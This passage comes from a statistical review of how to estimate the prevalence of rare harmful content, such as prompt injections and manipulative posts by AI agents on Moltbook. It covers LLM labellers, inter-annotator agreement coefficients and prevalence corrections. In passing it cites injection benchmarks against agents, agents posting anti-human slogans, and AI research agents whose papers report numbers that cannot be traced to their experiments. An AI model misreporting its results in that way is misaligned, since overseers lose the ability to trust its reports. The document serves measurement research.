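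This is an inference from the method, but the results for individual topics support it. Jiang and colleagues found 93.11% of technology posts safe, so at most 6.89% could have been malicious, while Zerhoudi and colleagues found 10.47% of technology items malicious. For economics, the malicious share was 6.34% in the first study and 48.46% in the second. Both topics share much of their vocabulary with malicious posts, whose characteristic words include "security", "token" and "wallet".

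Giving each class the same number of centroids doesn't inflate every rare class. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled topics in the same way, and the miscellaneous topic "Others" fell from 0.59% of posts to 0.01% of items despite having 20 centroids. The codebook's example of "Others" is a list of rugby fixtures, which resembles little else on Moltbook. Inflation is likely only when a rare class resembles a common one, as scams resemble ordinary talk about tokens.

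A simple test would separate the effect of the method from the effects of comments and later dates. Zerhoudi and colleagues could hold back a tenth of the labelled posts, calculate the centroids from the rest, and label the held-back posts by nearest centroid. About 1.4% should be labelled malicious. If 7% were, the method would explain most of the increase. The paper does not describe such a test.

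### Errors that several models share

Some teams check one model's labels against another's. This exposes errors that only one of them makes, but models that have learned from similar text can make the same error. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, therefore compared its model judges with people in deciding whether an injection had changed what an agent did. A committee of models came close to the human consensus, with a kappa of 0.918. GPT-4o-mini alone reached only 0.527 and found 60% of the cases that people had identified. It understated the rate of successful injections, giving 23.7% instead of 27.9%. It may not understate the rate of propaganda, which is a different task on different text.

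Yue and Vance found that all seven of their language models wrongly treat addressing someone as "you" as a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku labelled the sentence "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these two groups, respectively.

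Replacing "you" with "they" in non-toxic replies deep in a discussion lowered the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%, so the wording itself was causing many of the false positives. Because people address one another more often in replies, Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of a thread, while the human labels showed a slight fall. Showing the model the comment that each reply answered made the distortion larger.

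A labeller with this fault would also overstate toxicity in Moltbook comments relative to posts. The same fault might affect labels for manipulation, because posts that pressure readers usually address them directly, as do friendly greetings and installation guides.

Talk of autonomy could cause a similar error. The codebook of Jiang and colleagues lists anti-human rhetoric as manipulation. Posts on that theme often describe agents as independent, but so do many harmless posts. In one of the codebook's examples of a safe post, an agent works while its owner sleeps and calls this autonomy. A labeller that relied on vocabulary would confuse this post with one urging agents to stop obeying people, and several models could make the same mistake on the same post.

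Some evidence suggests that models label text as manipulative because of its subject, but no one has measured this effect. 10a Labs has warned about its broad manipulative class, and Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled 38.27% of items about identity, memory and consciousness as manipulative, a larger share than for any other topic. Researchers could adapt Yue and Vance's test by rewriting harmless posts about the autonomy of agents to be about nurses or teachers. If the model labelled the originals manipulative and the rewrites safe, the subject would be causing the label.

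### Auditing the codebook

A model can also disagree with people because the codebook's definitions are unclear. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose an audit to find such faults before a team labels its whole collection. The team first calculates precision and recall for each class on a development set with reference labels. It then identifies which classes the model confuses, and reads five to ten texts for each major confusion to find the cause. It rewrites the faulty definitions and tests the new codebook on texts not used in the revision.

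In the reading stage, the team sorts disagreements between the model's label and the reference label by four possible causes. The model may have broken a clear rule, the reference label may be wrong or inconsistent, the rule may be ambiguous or contradict another rule, or the case may require a new decision about what the category should include. Tai and Li revise the codebook only for ambiguous or contradictory rules, so that a team doesn't keep changing definitions just to raise its score.

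Tai and Li tested the audit with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on news reports of political violence in Pakistan. The model did worst on the category "other", which the codebook defined mainly as anything that fitted no other category. The definition of assassination included any case in which a body was found with bullet wounds, so the model assigned many unexplained killings to that class. Tai and Li revised the codebook to state when "other" applies and to require evidence that someone had singled out the victim of an assassination. On new reports, the F1 score for "other", which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

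They did not change the definition of government attacks on civilians, another category where the model did poorly. The model found only 46% of these attacks, but the reference labels were inconsistent. Near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses were sometimes labelled as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on combatants. Rewriting the definition to fit those labels could have raised the score without making the measurement more accurate.

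A second case involved politicians' statements after European summits. Under one rule, statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do were descriptive, but under another, statements about the future could count as claiming credit. Clarifying these conflicting rules raised the average F1 across classes from 0.65 to 0.68 on new statements.

Llama and Google's Gemma both had trouble distinguishing assassination from "other", and the revised definitions helped both. But on the summit statements, a revision designed for Gemma raised its F1 for the target class by 0.04 and lowered Llama's by 0.03. A team therefore has to audit the codebook with the model that will do the labelling. Even then, a higher F1 shows only that the model's labels match the reference labels more closely, and the reference labels may not capture the intended concept.

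Jiang and colleagues' codebook for Moltbook posts puts hate speech and discrimination under "toxic" and anti-human rhetoric under "manipulative", so Hackerclaw's "No more humans" fits both. They describe no rule for choosing between the two classes, whereas 10a Labs chooses the more severe class. Adding such a rule to the codebook would make the two studies' classes easier to compare, though it would not change the combined total for the two classes.

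Auditing the malicious class would take more labelling. Tai and Li aimed for about 100 test documents per class where enough existed. If 1.43% of posts are malicious, a random sample would need about 7,000 posts to contain 100 malicious ones, though stratified sampling would reduce that number.

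## Checking whether annotators agree

Researchers calculate a labeller's recall and false positive rate by comparing its labels with reference labels assigned by people. But people disagree about what counts as manipulation or an attack. To measure how often they disagree, researchers have two or more annotators label the same posts independently. They summarise the result as a reliability coefficient, which measures how much the annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. For a rare category, the same set of labels can give a coefficient of 0.49 or 0.98, depending on the formula.

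### Several coefficients from one table

In an invented example, two annotators label 1,000 posts.

| | Second annotator: adversarial | Second annotator: not adversarial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: adversarial | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First annotator: not adversarial | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement, Pa, is the share of posts that receive the same label from both, here (10 + 970) / 1,000, or 98%. Nearly all of it comes from harmless posts, and two annotators who never marked anything would reach 100%. Most coefficients therefore subtract Pe, the agreement expected by chance, and divide by the largest possible gain over chance:

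coefficient = (Pa − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

The coefficients differ in how they define chance.

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). Its chance term, Pe, is the agreement expected if the annotators labeled at random but each still marked the same share of posts. In the example each marks 2%, so Pe = 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, and kappa is 0.0192 / 0.0392, or 0.49.

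Krippendorff's alpha (1970) is calculated from disagreement and allows any number of annotators. It is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from all annotators' pooled labels. Here Do is 2% and De is about 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.92%, so alpha is also 0.49.

The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993, assumes that annotators labeling by chance would choose each of two classes half the time. Pe is then always 0.5, and the formula reduces to 2Pa − 1, which is 0.96 here.

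*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) proposed AC1, which assumes that annotators guess only when they can't decide. Nobody can observe how often they guess, so Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of posts that the annotators mark. This equals 1 when they mark half the posts and is close to 0 when they mark very few. Guesses agree half the time, so chance agreement is half of this, Pe = 2p(1 − p) = 0.0392, and AC1 is 0.98.

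Agreement on positives is the share of both annotators' positive labels that the other annotator matched, which here is 2 × 10 / (20 + 20), or 0.50. It equals the F1 score that one annotator would get if the other's labels were the reference. It does not correct for chance agreement.

For comparison, suppose the same annotators label a balanced set of 1,000 posts. Both mark 490, neither marks another 490, and they again disagree on 20.

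| Measure | Rare category | Balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| PABAK | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Agreement on positives | 0.50 | 0.98 |

### Why kappa falls when positives are rare

Cicchetti and Feinstein (1990), in *High agreement but low kappa*, called results like the one in the middle column a paradox. Gwet showed how the paradox arises by deriving kappa from the annotators' error rates. Annotators who each mislabel 1% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless posts, with independent errors, would produce both of the tables above, apart from rounding. They would agree on 98% of posts whatever the prevalence, but their kappa would vary with it.

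| True prevalence | Kappa | One annotator's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 92% |
| 1% | 0.49 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 9% |

Gwet blames the fall in the middle column on a fault in kappa, because the annotators are equally skilled in every row. But the last column falls as well. At a prevalence of 1%, half of the posts that each annotator marks as attacks are harmless. A study that counts attacks depends on those labels, so a low kappa is a fair warning that they are unreliable.

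Because kappa depends on prevalence, a value from a sample enriched with attacks doesn't apply to the whole site. Thompson and Walter conclude in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* that reliability studies should use populations in which the category is about as common as in the real application. The kappa of 0.64 between Jose and colleagues' model and one expert, for example, comes from specially selected posts. If half of those posts were propaganda, and the model and the expert each independently mislabelled 10% of the propaganda and 10% of the other posts, their kappa would be 0.64. With the same error rates, kappa would be about 0.30 on a site where 6.3% of posts were propaganda.

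### Which coefficient to trust for a rare category

AC1 and PABAK can be close to 1 even when the annotators never agree on a positive. Suppose two annotators each mark ten of 1,000 posts as adversarial, and no post is marked by both. Agreement would be 98%, PABAK 0.96 and AC1 0.98, but kappa would be −0.01 and agreement on positives zero.

Gwet's own example has this pattern. Two raters classify 125 people. One puts two people in the rare class, and the other puts five different people there. The raters agree on 94.4% of people, and Gwet considers it a paradox that Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. AC1 is 0.94, which is reasonable for checking whether most people belong in the common class, but the raters' labels are useless for finding the people in the rare class.

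AC1 also depends on how people guess. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on the kappa paradox, points out that AC1's chance term cannot exceed 0.5, even if some annotators classify at random. Two annotators who each marked 2% of posts at random would agree on 96% of them, giving a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.96. If they tossed a fair coin for each post, AC1 would be about 0, but people who expect few attacks are more likely to guess "harmless".

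A different weakness of kappa is that a few labels can change it a lot. If the second annotator in the first table also marked five of the posts that only the first annotator had marked, kappa would rise from 0.49 to 0.66. On Landis and Koch's scale, this moves it from "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) to "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80). *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these boundaries were arbitrary. The scale was made for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1 because the two coefficients' values aren't comparable.

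Two studies from 2026 show that a single agreement coefficient can hide important information. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), a language model annotated the steps in AI agents' reasoning, and three experts reviewed a sample of its annotations. One pair of experts agreed on 98.8% of 415 annotations, with a PABAK of 0.976 and a kappa of −0.006. These figures are consistent with one expert rejecting two annotations and the other rejecting three different ones. The high PABAK correctly indicates that both experts rejected very few annotations, but it isn't evidence that they can recognise a faulty one.

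*Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's labels with human ones for whether conversations were in English. On 210 records, AC1 was 0.995, but the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between two sets of labels, was only 0.705. Nearly all the records were in English. Both values would result if the model and the human agreed that one record was not in English and disagreed about one other. All the evidence about how well the model recognises other languages would then come from those two records.

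A study of a rare category should therefore publish the table of counts along with agreement on positives. The four counts take up hardly more space than a coefficient, and readers can use them to calculate any coefficient they prefer. They also show how many positives the result depends on. With more than two classes, the full table shows which classes the annotators confuse.

### Three kappas for the harm labels on Moltbook

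Jiang and colleagues had two annotators label posts on the five-level scale from "safe" to "malicious", and they report three kappas.

| Stage | Posts | Kappa for harm level | Kappa for topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 100 pilot posts | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| After discussing disagreements and revising the codebook | The same 100 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| With the final codebook | The remaining sampled posts | 0.71 | 0.80 |

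The 0.44 measures how closely two AI researchers' understandings of harm matched before they had worked out the rules. They already agreed well on topics, so the difficulty was specific to harm.

The agreement score of 0.75 is not a fair measure of the revised codebook, because the annotators had just discussed the ambiguous posts among these 100. They could agree by remembering their decisions, even on cases the written rules still didn't settle.

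Of the three values, 0.71 is the best measure of reliability, because the annotators worked independently on posts they hadn't discussed. Another team using the same codebook might still agree less, since these two annotators wrote it and share an understanding of it that may not be fully written down.

Repeated posts probably raised this figure too. If the annotators assigned the five levels in roughly the published proportions, a kappa of 0.71 means they disagreed on about 36 of the remaining 281 posts. About 29 of the 281 would be copies of the Hackerclaw slogan. If both annotators gave every copy the same label, their kappa on the other posts would be about 0.56. The kappa also provides almost no information about the malicious class, which would have only about four posts.

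The annotators then settled their remaining disagreements by discussion, and the team used the agreed labels to test GPT-5.2. The three kappas don't measure how reliable these labels are. To measure that, a second pair of annotators would have to label the same posts and settle their own disagreements, so that their agreed labels could be compared with the first pair's.

### Rare signs of manipulation in fraud reports

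Wen, Ogot and colleagues (2026), in *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud*, asked whether victims' reports described each of eleven manipulation tactics. Two annotators trained in digital forensics independently labelled 228 of the 10,994 reports. Their kappa averaged 0.68 across the tactics and was highest, at 0.88, for claiming an organisation's authority. It fell to 0.48 for building rapport and 0.49 for giving the victim something to create an obligation, both of which had fewer than 30 positive cases.

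Wen and colleagues attribute the two low values to kappa's instability when positives are rare. Rarity could account for the gap. If each annotator marked a quarter of the reports and they disagreed on 12% of all reports, kappa would be 0.68. If they still disagreed on 12% but each marked only 30 reports, kappa would be about 0.48.

The labels for the rare tactics would still be poor. In that second case, the annotators would agree on about 16 or 17 positives and disagree on about 27 reports, so agreement on positives would be only about 0.55. Rapport and obligation may also be harder to recognise than a claim to represent a bank, but we can't tell from kappa alone.

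Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled the full collection, agreed with the two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.69. Its kappa was 0.57 for rapport and 0.42 for obligation, so the average overstates its agreement with them on obligation.

### Comparing models with people

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, made the same comparison across 14 political science studies. The researchers, 13 language models and 165 crowd workers applied the same codebooks to texts from each study. The researchers and the models labelled 100 texts per study, and the researchers did not discuss difficult cases.

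Agreement among the researchers ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. In four studies, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 even though raw agreement exceeded 85%.

In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61. Every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an average alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the researchers. In the other seven studies, the researchers' average was 0.28, and the same models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. Models also disagreed with one another more on texts that divided the researchers. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that a model's label isn't necessarily wrong when it differs from a person's.

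An experiment with one of the codebooks, used to identify texts about an adversary's domestic politics, supports this. After the team added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha among the researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models also agreed with them more. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

GPT-5.5 helped draft the main codebooks from the published articles, which might have given the models an advantage, but the team found the same pattern in a separate test with three studies' original codebooks. A more serious limit is that a model can easily match human annotators who barely agree with each other. In the less reliable studies, a model could do as well as a human annotator and still be of little use for estimating prevalence.

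Agreement between models is an even weaker test. In a pilot on astronomy research questions, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found a kappa of 0.17 between human annotators and 0.60 between two frontier models from different companies. The models gave identical labels to 67 of 90 items. A team that compared only the two models would have reported a kappa more than three times the human one. The paper recommends using fewer categories, choosing criteria that annotators can check, and measuring human agreement before using the labels to score a model.

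### Agreement is not correctness

Reliability is how consistently annotators apply a label, and validity is whether the label captures what the study is meant to measure. Annotators can be perfectly reliable and still label the text incorrectly, because every agreement coefficient counts a shared mistake as agreement.

Suppose ten of 1,000 posts are attacks and another ten are warnings that quote an attack. Both annotators overlook the quotation marks and mark all 20 posts as attacks. Their kappa is 1 because they agree on every post, although half of their positive labels are wrong. The annotators in the first table also marked 20 posts each, and if their errors were independent, about half of those labels were wrong too. They were no less accurate, but their kappa was 0.49 because they made different mistakes.

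Annotators can find many of their errors by discussing the posts they disagree on, provided they make different mistakes. If they make the same mistake on a post, they agree on its label and have no reason to discuss it. When Thompson and Walter consider whether kappa can serve as evidence of validity, they caution that errors may not be independent.

A model can learn the same mistake from people. If annotators label any post as manipulation when an agent asks for more freedom, and the team uses their labels as examples in the model's prompt, the model may learn to do the same. Its agreement with the annotators will then rise, and so will its false positive rate. The team can't detect the problem by testing the model on more posts labelled by the same people. It would need posts whose correct labels it knows independently, such as attacks and harmless posts it wrote itself, or annotators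 who haven't seen the first group's examples.

### How errors in reference labels carry over

Errors in the reference labels affect every later correction. Suppose the true prevalence is 1%, and the team relies on a single annotator who mislabels 1% of attacks and 1% of harmless posts. This annotator marks 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 99%, or 1.98%, of posts as attacks. A method that perfectly corrects another labeller to match this annotator will also give 1.98%, almost twice the true prevalence. Labelling more posts the same way will make the estimate more precise, but it will still centre on 1.98%.

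The team could even adjust an estimate that is already right. A perfect labeller marks exactly the 1% of posts that are attacks, but half of the annotator's positives are false, so the labeller's recall against the reference labels appears to be only 50%. The team would conclude that the labeller misses half of the attacks and would double its raw share from 1% to 2%.

Adding annotators reduces this error if their mistakes are independent. With three annotators like this one and a majority vote, the reference share falls from 1.98% to 1.03%. The third annotator needs to read only the posts on which the first two disagree, about 20 in every 1,000. But if all three make the same mistake, the vote doesn't correct it. It helps if the third annotator has more information, such as the whole thread or the code that a post links to.

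*Thomson* (2026), which describes how to collect expert labels for testing model judges, recommends that annotators label independently before any discussion and then reconcile selected cases. If they talk first, their errors are no longer independent, and their agreement partly reflects persuasion.

### Keeping disagreement as a range

Annotators should settle a disagreement through discussion when one of them missed a fact or broke a written rule. Someone who overlooked a hidden instruction will usually accept the correction. Other disagreements remain after everyone has read the post carefully and the team has clarified the codebook. For example, a definition of manipulation may not determine whether a post recruiting for an invented religion is sincere pressure or a joke. If annotators are forced to agree on such posts, the prevalence estimate will look more certain than the definition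 allows.

For these cases, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as negative and the upper bound counts every one as positive:

share of clear positives ≤ prevalence ≤ share of clear positives + share of ambiguous texts.

In the first table, treating all 20 disputed posts as ambiguous gives a range of 1% to 3%. If rereading shows that 15 of them are harmless under a written rule and the other five are still ambiguous, the range narrows to 1% to 1.5%. Nakamura and colleagues advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible, because marking too many texts as ambiguous only widens the range, while marking too few can make the range exclude the true prevalence.

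One method for a large collection uses disagreement between several models to find texts that are probably ambiguous, then has people judge ambiguity in a random sample. For example, the models might disagree on 3% of all posts. If people find that 2% of the sampled posts are ambiguous, but the models disagreed on 2.5% of them, then model disagreement overstated ambiguity in the sample by half a percentage point. Subtracting that from 3% gives an estimate of 2.5% for the whole collection.

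The basic range assumes that the labels of unambiguous texts are correct. If every annotator and model makes the same mistake about a post, the post counts as unambiguous and the range doesn't reflect the error. The range can also be wide relative to the prevalence when a category is rare. If 1% of posts are clearly manipulative and another 2.5% are ambiguous, the range runs from 1% to 3.5%, and a second study could report any rate within it without contradicting the first.

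## Correcting the raw share for labelling errors

With reference labels for a validation sample, a team can estimate how far the labeller's raw share is from the prevalence and correct for the difference. The three main corrections are Rogan–Gladen, precision and recall, and prediction-powered inference.

In the running example, 2,000 of 200,000 posts are adversarial, and the labeller marks 5.75% of all posts as adversarial. Suppose people label a random validation sample of 2,000 posts, and its proportions happen to match those of the whole corpus.

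| | Adversarial | Not adversarial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller marks positive | 16 | 99 | 115 |
| Labeller marks negative | 4 | 1,881 | 1,885 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

### Rogan–Gladen

The raw share equals f + (r − f)·θ, where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and θ is the prevalence. Solving for θ gives

θ = (raw share − f) / (r − f).

In the example, this gives (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.0075 / 0.75, or 1%. Subtracting f removes slightly more than the false positives, because only harmless posts can be false positives. Dividing by r − f instead of r corrects for this.

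Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to labels from language models and estimates r and f from items that people have also labelled.

The correction can also raise a figure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checked the work of transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. With a recall that low, a raw share of 10% would imply a true share of 29% to 56%, depending on the error rates assumed. The paper offers this range only as a rough illustration, because the correction requires recall and the raw share to be in the same unit, and the paper measures recall by kinds of defect but the raw share by turns of conversation.

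### Precision and recall

Multiplying the raw share by precision gives the share of posts that the labeller marks correctly, which is 0.0575 × 0.139, or 0.8%. These are only 80% of the adversarial posts, so dividing by recall gives the prevalence:

θ = raw share × precision / recall = 0.0575 × 0.139 / 0.80 = 1%.

The raw share is therefore too high when precision is below recall, and too low when precision is above it.

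In Nakibly and Babo's GitHub search, for example, the model's attack labels had a precision of 3.1% and included 74% of the attacks that reviewers found. Multiplying the model's rate of 7.1 per million by 0.031 / 0.74 gives the reviewers' rate of 0.3 per million.

When all the rates come from the same corpus, this correction is algebraically equivalent to Rogan–Gladen. Precision is r·θ divided by the raw share, so multiplying precision by the raw share and dividing by r gives θ, which Rogan–Gladen also recovers from the same four counts.

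### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a correction that doesn't require separate error rates. For a prevalence, it is

estimate = raw share of the corpus + average of (reference label − labeller's label),

where each label is 1 for adversarial and 0 otherwise, and the average is over the validation sample. A missed attack contributes +1, a false positive −1 and a correct label 0. The sample above has 4 misses and 99 false positives, so the average is (4 − 99) / 2,000, or −4.75 percentage points. Adding this to 5.75% gives 1%.

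Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumptions about how the labeller works or how accurate it is. A poor labeller makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the validation sample must still be comparable to the rest of the corpus, and that the labeller must not have learned from it. If a team rewrites the labeller's prompt until it does well on the validation sample, the labeller will make fewer errors there than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

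*PPI++* (2023) introduced a tuned version, which for a prevalence is

estimate = hand-labelled share + λ·(raw share of the corpus − raw share of the sample).

The hand-labelled share is the share of the validation sample that people marked adversarial. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 leaves the labeller out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the labeller is biased, so a team can choose the λ that gives the lowest variance.

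When labels are yes-or-no and the corpus is much larger than the sample, the best λ is the adversarial share of flagged posts minus the adversarial share of unflagged posts. In the example, this is 13.9% − 0.2%, or about 0.14, which is low, so the labeller's output should have little influence on the estimate.

### The same sample, different estimates

A real validation sample won't match the corpus exactly. Suppose the labeller makes 109 false positives in the sample instead of 99, an ordinary chance variation. The sample's raw share is then 6.25%, while the corpus's is still 5.75%. People still find 20 adversarial posts among the 2,000 in the sample, or 1%.

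The corrections now disagree, and their formulas can all be rewritten to show why:

estimate = hand-labelled share + k·(raw share of the corpus − raw share of the sample).

They differ only in the multiplier k.

| Method | k | k in this sample | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 0 | 0 | 1.00% |
| PPI++ | λ | 0.12 | 0.94% |
| Precision and recall | hand-labelled share / raw share of the sample | 0.16 | 0.92% |
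| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 1 | 0.50% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1 / (r − f) | 1.34 | 0.33% |

Ten extra false positives reduce the Rogan–Gladen estimate by two-thirds. With a labeller this prone to false positives, the half-point gap between the raw shares is mostly due to chance, but Rogan–Gladen treats all of it as a difference in prevalence and enlarges it by dividing by r − f. PPI++ estimates how much of the gap reflects real attacks and adjusts by only that much.

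### What comparisons of the estimators found

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ranking holds generally. When the sample is large and the labeller is imperfect but has a recall above its false positive rate, Rogan–Gladen has a higher variance than ordinary prediction-powered inference. PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance that any standard method can reach from the same yes-or-no labels.

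They also simulated collections of 2,000 items with prevalences from 10% to 90% and human labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the items. All the corrections reduced the raw share's bias, but Rogan–Gladen still had considerable bias when only about 20 items had human labels. Intervals from PPI++ were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference. When recall and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

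The team found the same order in real data on which of two chatbots' answers people preferred. With human labels for a tenth of the comparisons, 90% intervals for the share preferring one chatbot were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and similar methods, 35 to 44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

None of these tests involved a prevalence as low as 1%, but the variance formulas that Chen and colleagues give also apply there. In the running example, using 2,000 validation labels with PPI++ gives an estimate with the same variance as about 2,230 labels used alone. The equivalent is only about 400 labels with ordinary prediction-powered inference and about 230 with Rogan–Gladen. A team with a random validation sample would therefore get a much better estimate from the hand-labelled share alone than from Rogan–Gladen. The precision and recall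 correction, which is rarely included in these comparisons, does almost as well as PPI++ here, at about 2,210 labels.

PPI++ saves few human labels in the example because the labeller is poor. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by about R², the squared correlation between the labeller's labels and the reference labels. For the example's labeller, R² is 10%. The earlier phrase list finds only 30% of attacks but wrongly marks just 0.1% of harmless posts. Its R² is 22%, so it would save more than twice as many labels. A labeller with 80% recall and the same 0.1% false positive rate would save 71% of the labels.

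### Borrowing error rates from other text

A team with no reference labels of its own may want to use published error rates, but a published precision can give the wrong estimate because precision rises with prevalence. Suppose the example's labeller, with r and f unchanged, marks 8.75% of the posts on a second forum where 5% are adversarial. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct share, (0.0875 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 5%. Using the first forum's precision of 13.9% gives 0.0875 × 0.139 / 0.80, or 1.5%, because the labeller's precision on the second forum is 45.7%.

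Using precision from a test set enriched with attacks causes the opposite error. If a fifth of the test posts are attacks, the labeller's precision there is 80%, the same as its recall. Precision divided by recall is then 1, so the correction would leave the original forum's raw share at 5.75%.

Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on prevalence in this way, but they carry over only if the attacks and the harmless posts are similar in both places. If r′ and f′ are the borrowed rates, and r and f the true ones, then the Rogan–Gladen estimate is wrong by

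[θ·(r − r′) + (1 − θ)·(f − f′)] / (r′ − f′).

When the prevalence θ is 1%, an error of one percentage point in recall changes the estimate by about 0.01 points. The same error in the false positive rate f changes it by 1.3 points, which is more than the prevalence. Suppose a third forum also has a prevalence of 1%, but more coin promotion there raises f to 6%. A team that borrowed an f of 5% would estimate the prevalence at 2.3%.

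Even a respectable validation set can leave f this uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge which of 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. It estimated the model's error rates from 164 pairs and assumed they held for the rest. The model wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, so f was 3.2%. One more error would have raised f to 4.3% and reduced a low corrected share by about 1.3 percentage points.

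Correcting two models' results with error rates measured on only one model's text can even reverse the comparison between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was correct 4.8 percentage points more often. Two other models judged the answers, and Fiedler corrected both sets of judgements with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers.

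| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 |
| Raw judgements | −12.7 and −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 and −21.8 |
| PPI++ with labels for both models | +14.9 and +13.7 |

Each row gives one figure per judge. The judges recognised about 98% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so the raw judgements favoured Qwen. The borrowed correction made the error about 2.2 times as large for one judge and 1.6 times as large for the other. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but greatly overstated its lead. A team comparing Moltbook posts with comments would face the same risk if it validated its labeller only on posts.

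PPI++ has the same problem when the validation labels come from a different source. Fiedler shows that λ must then equal 1 / (r − f) for the estimate to be unbiased, which turns PPI++ into Rogan–Gladen. If the labelled sample is drawn from the corpus itself, its raw share differs from the corpus's only by chance, so the estimate needs little adjustment for the gap. If the sample comes from elsewhere, the gap may reflect a real difference in prevalence, so the estimate has to be adjusted by the full gap, scaled up by 1 / (r − f).

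### Estimating recall when attacks are rare

Reading only flagged posts measures precision but not recall, so *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses human labels for samples of both flagged and unflagged items.

In the earlier stratified sample, people labelled 500 flagged and 500 unflagged posts and found about 70 adversarial posts in the first group and one in the second. Recall might seem to be 70/71, or 99%. But each flagged post in the sample represents 23 posts in the corpus, and each unflagged one represents 377. With those weights,

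recall = (70 × 23) / (70 × 23 + 1 × 377) = 1,610 / 1,987 = 81%.

Precision is 14% with or without weights, because every flagged post has the same weight. With the weighted recall, the corrected prevalence is 0.0575 × 0.14 / 0.81, or 0.99%. With the unweighted recall, it would be 0.82%.

Because the team fixed how many posts it drew from each group, the sample's weighted raw share is exactly 5.75%, the same as the corpus's. The gap that k multiplies is then zero, so all the corrections give 0.99%, which is also the estimate from adding up the weighted human labels. These 1,000 labels are about as informative as 2,200 from a simple random sample. That gain is much larger than the one PPI++ gives with random sampling, so the choice of sample matters more here than the choice of formula.

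### Misattributed numbers in papers by AI agents

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) used weighted precision and recall to test a program that checks papers by AI research agents. The program tries to trace each reported number to the experiment that the paper says produced it. It searches the agent's result files for the number and compares the words around it in the paper with the description in the file. It then repeats the comparison with slightly altered numbers to see whether the match could be a coincidence. If the evidence is strong enough, it certifies the number as traceable.

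Here the program identifies traceable numbers instead of attacks, and it misses most of them. To measure the share it misses, people labelled a held-out sample of 60 numbers.

| | Traceable | Not traceable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| Not certified | 19 | 12 | 31 |

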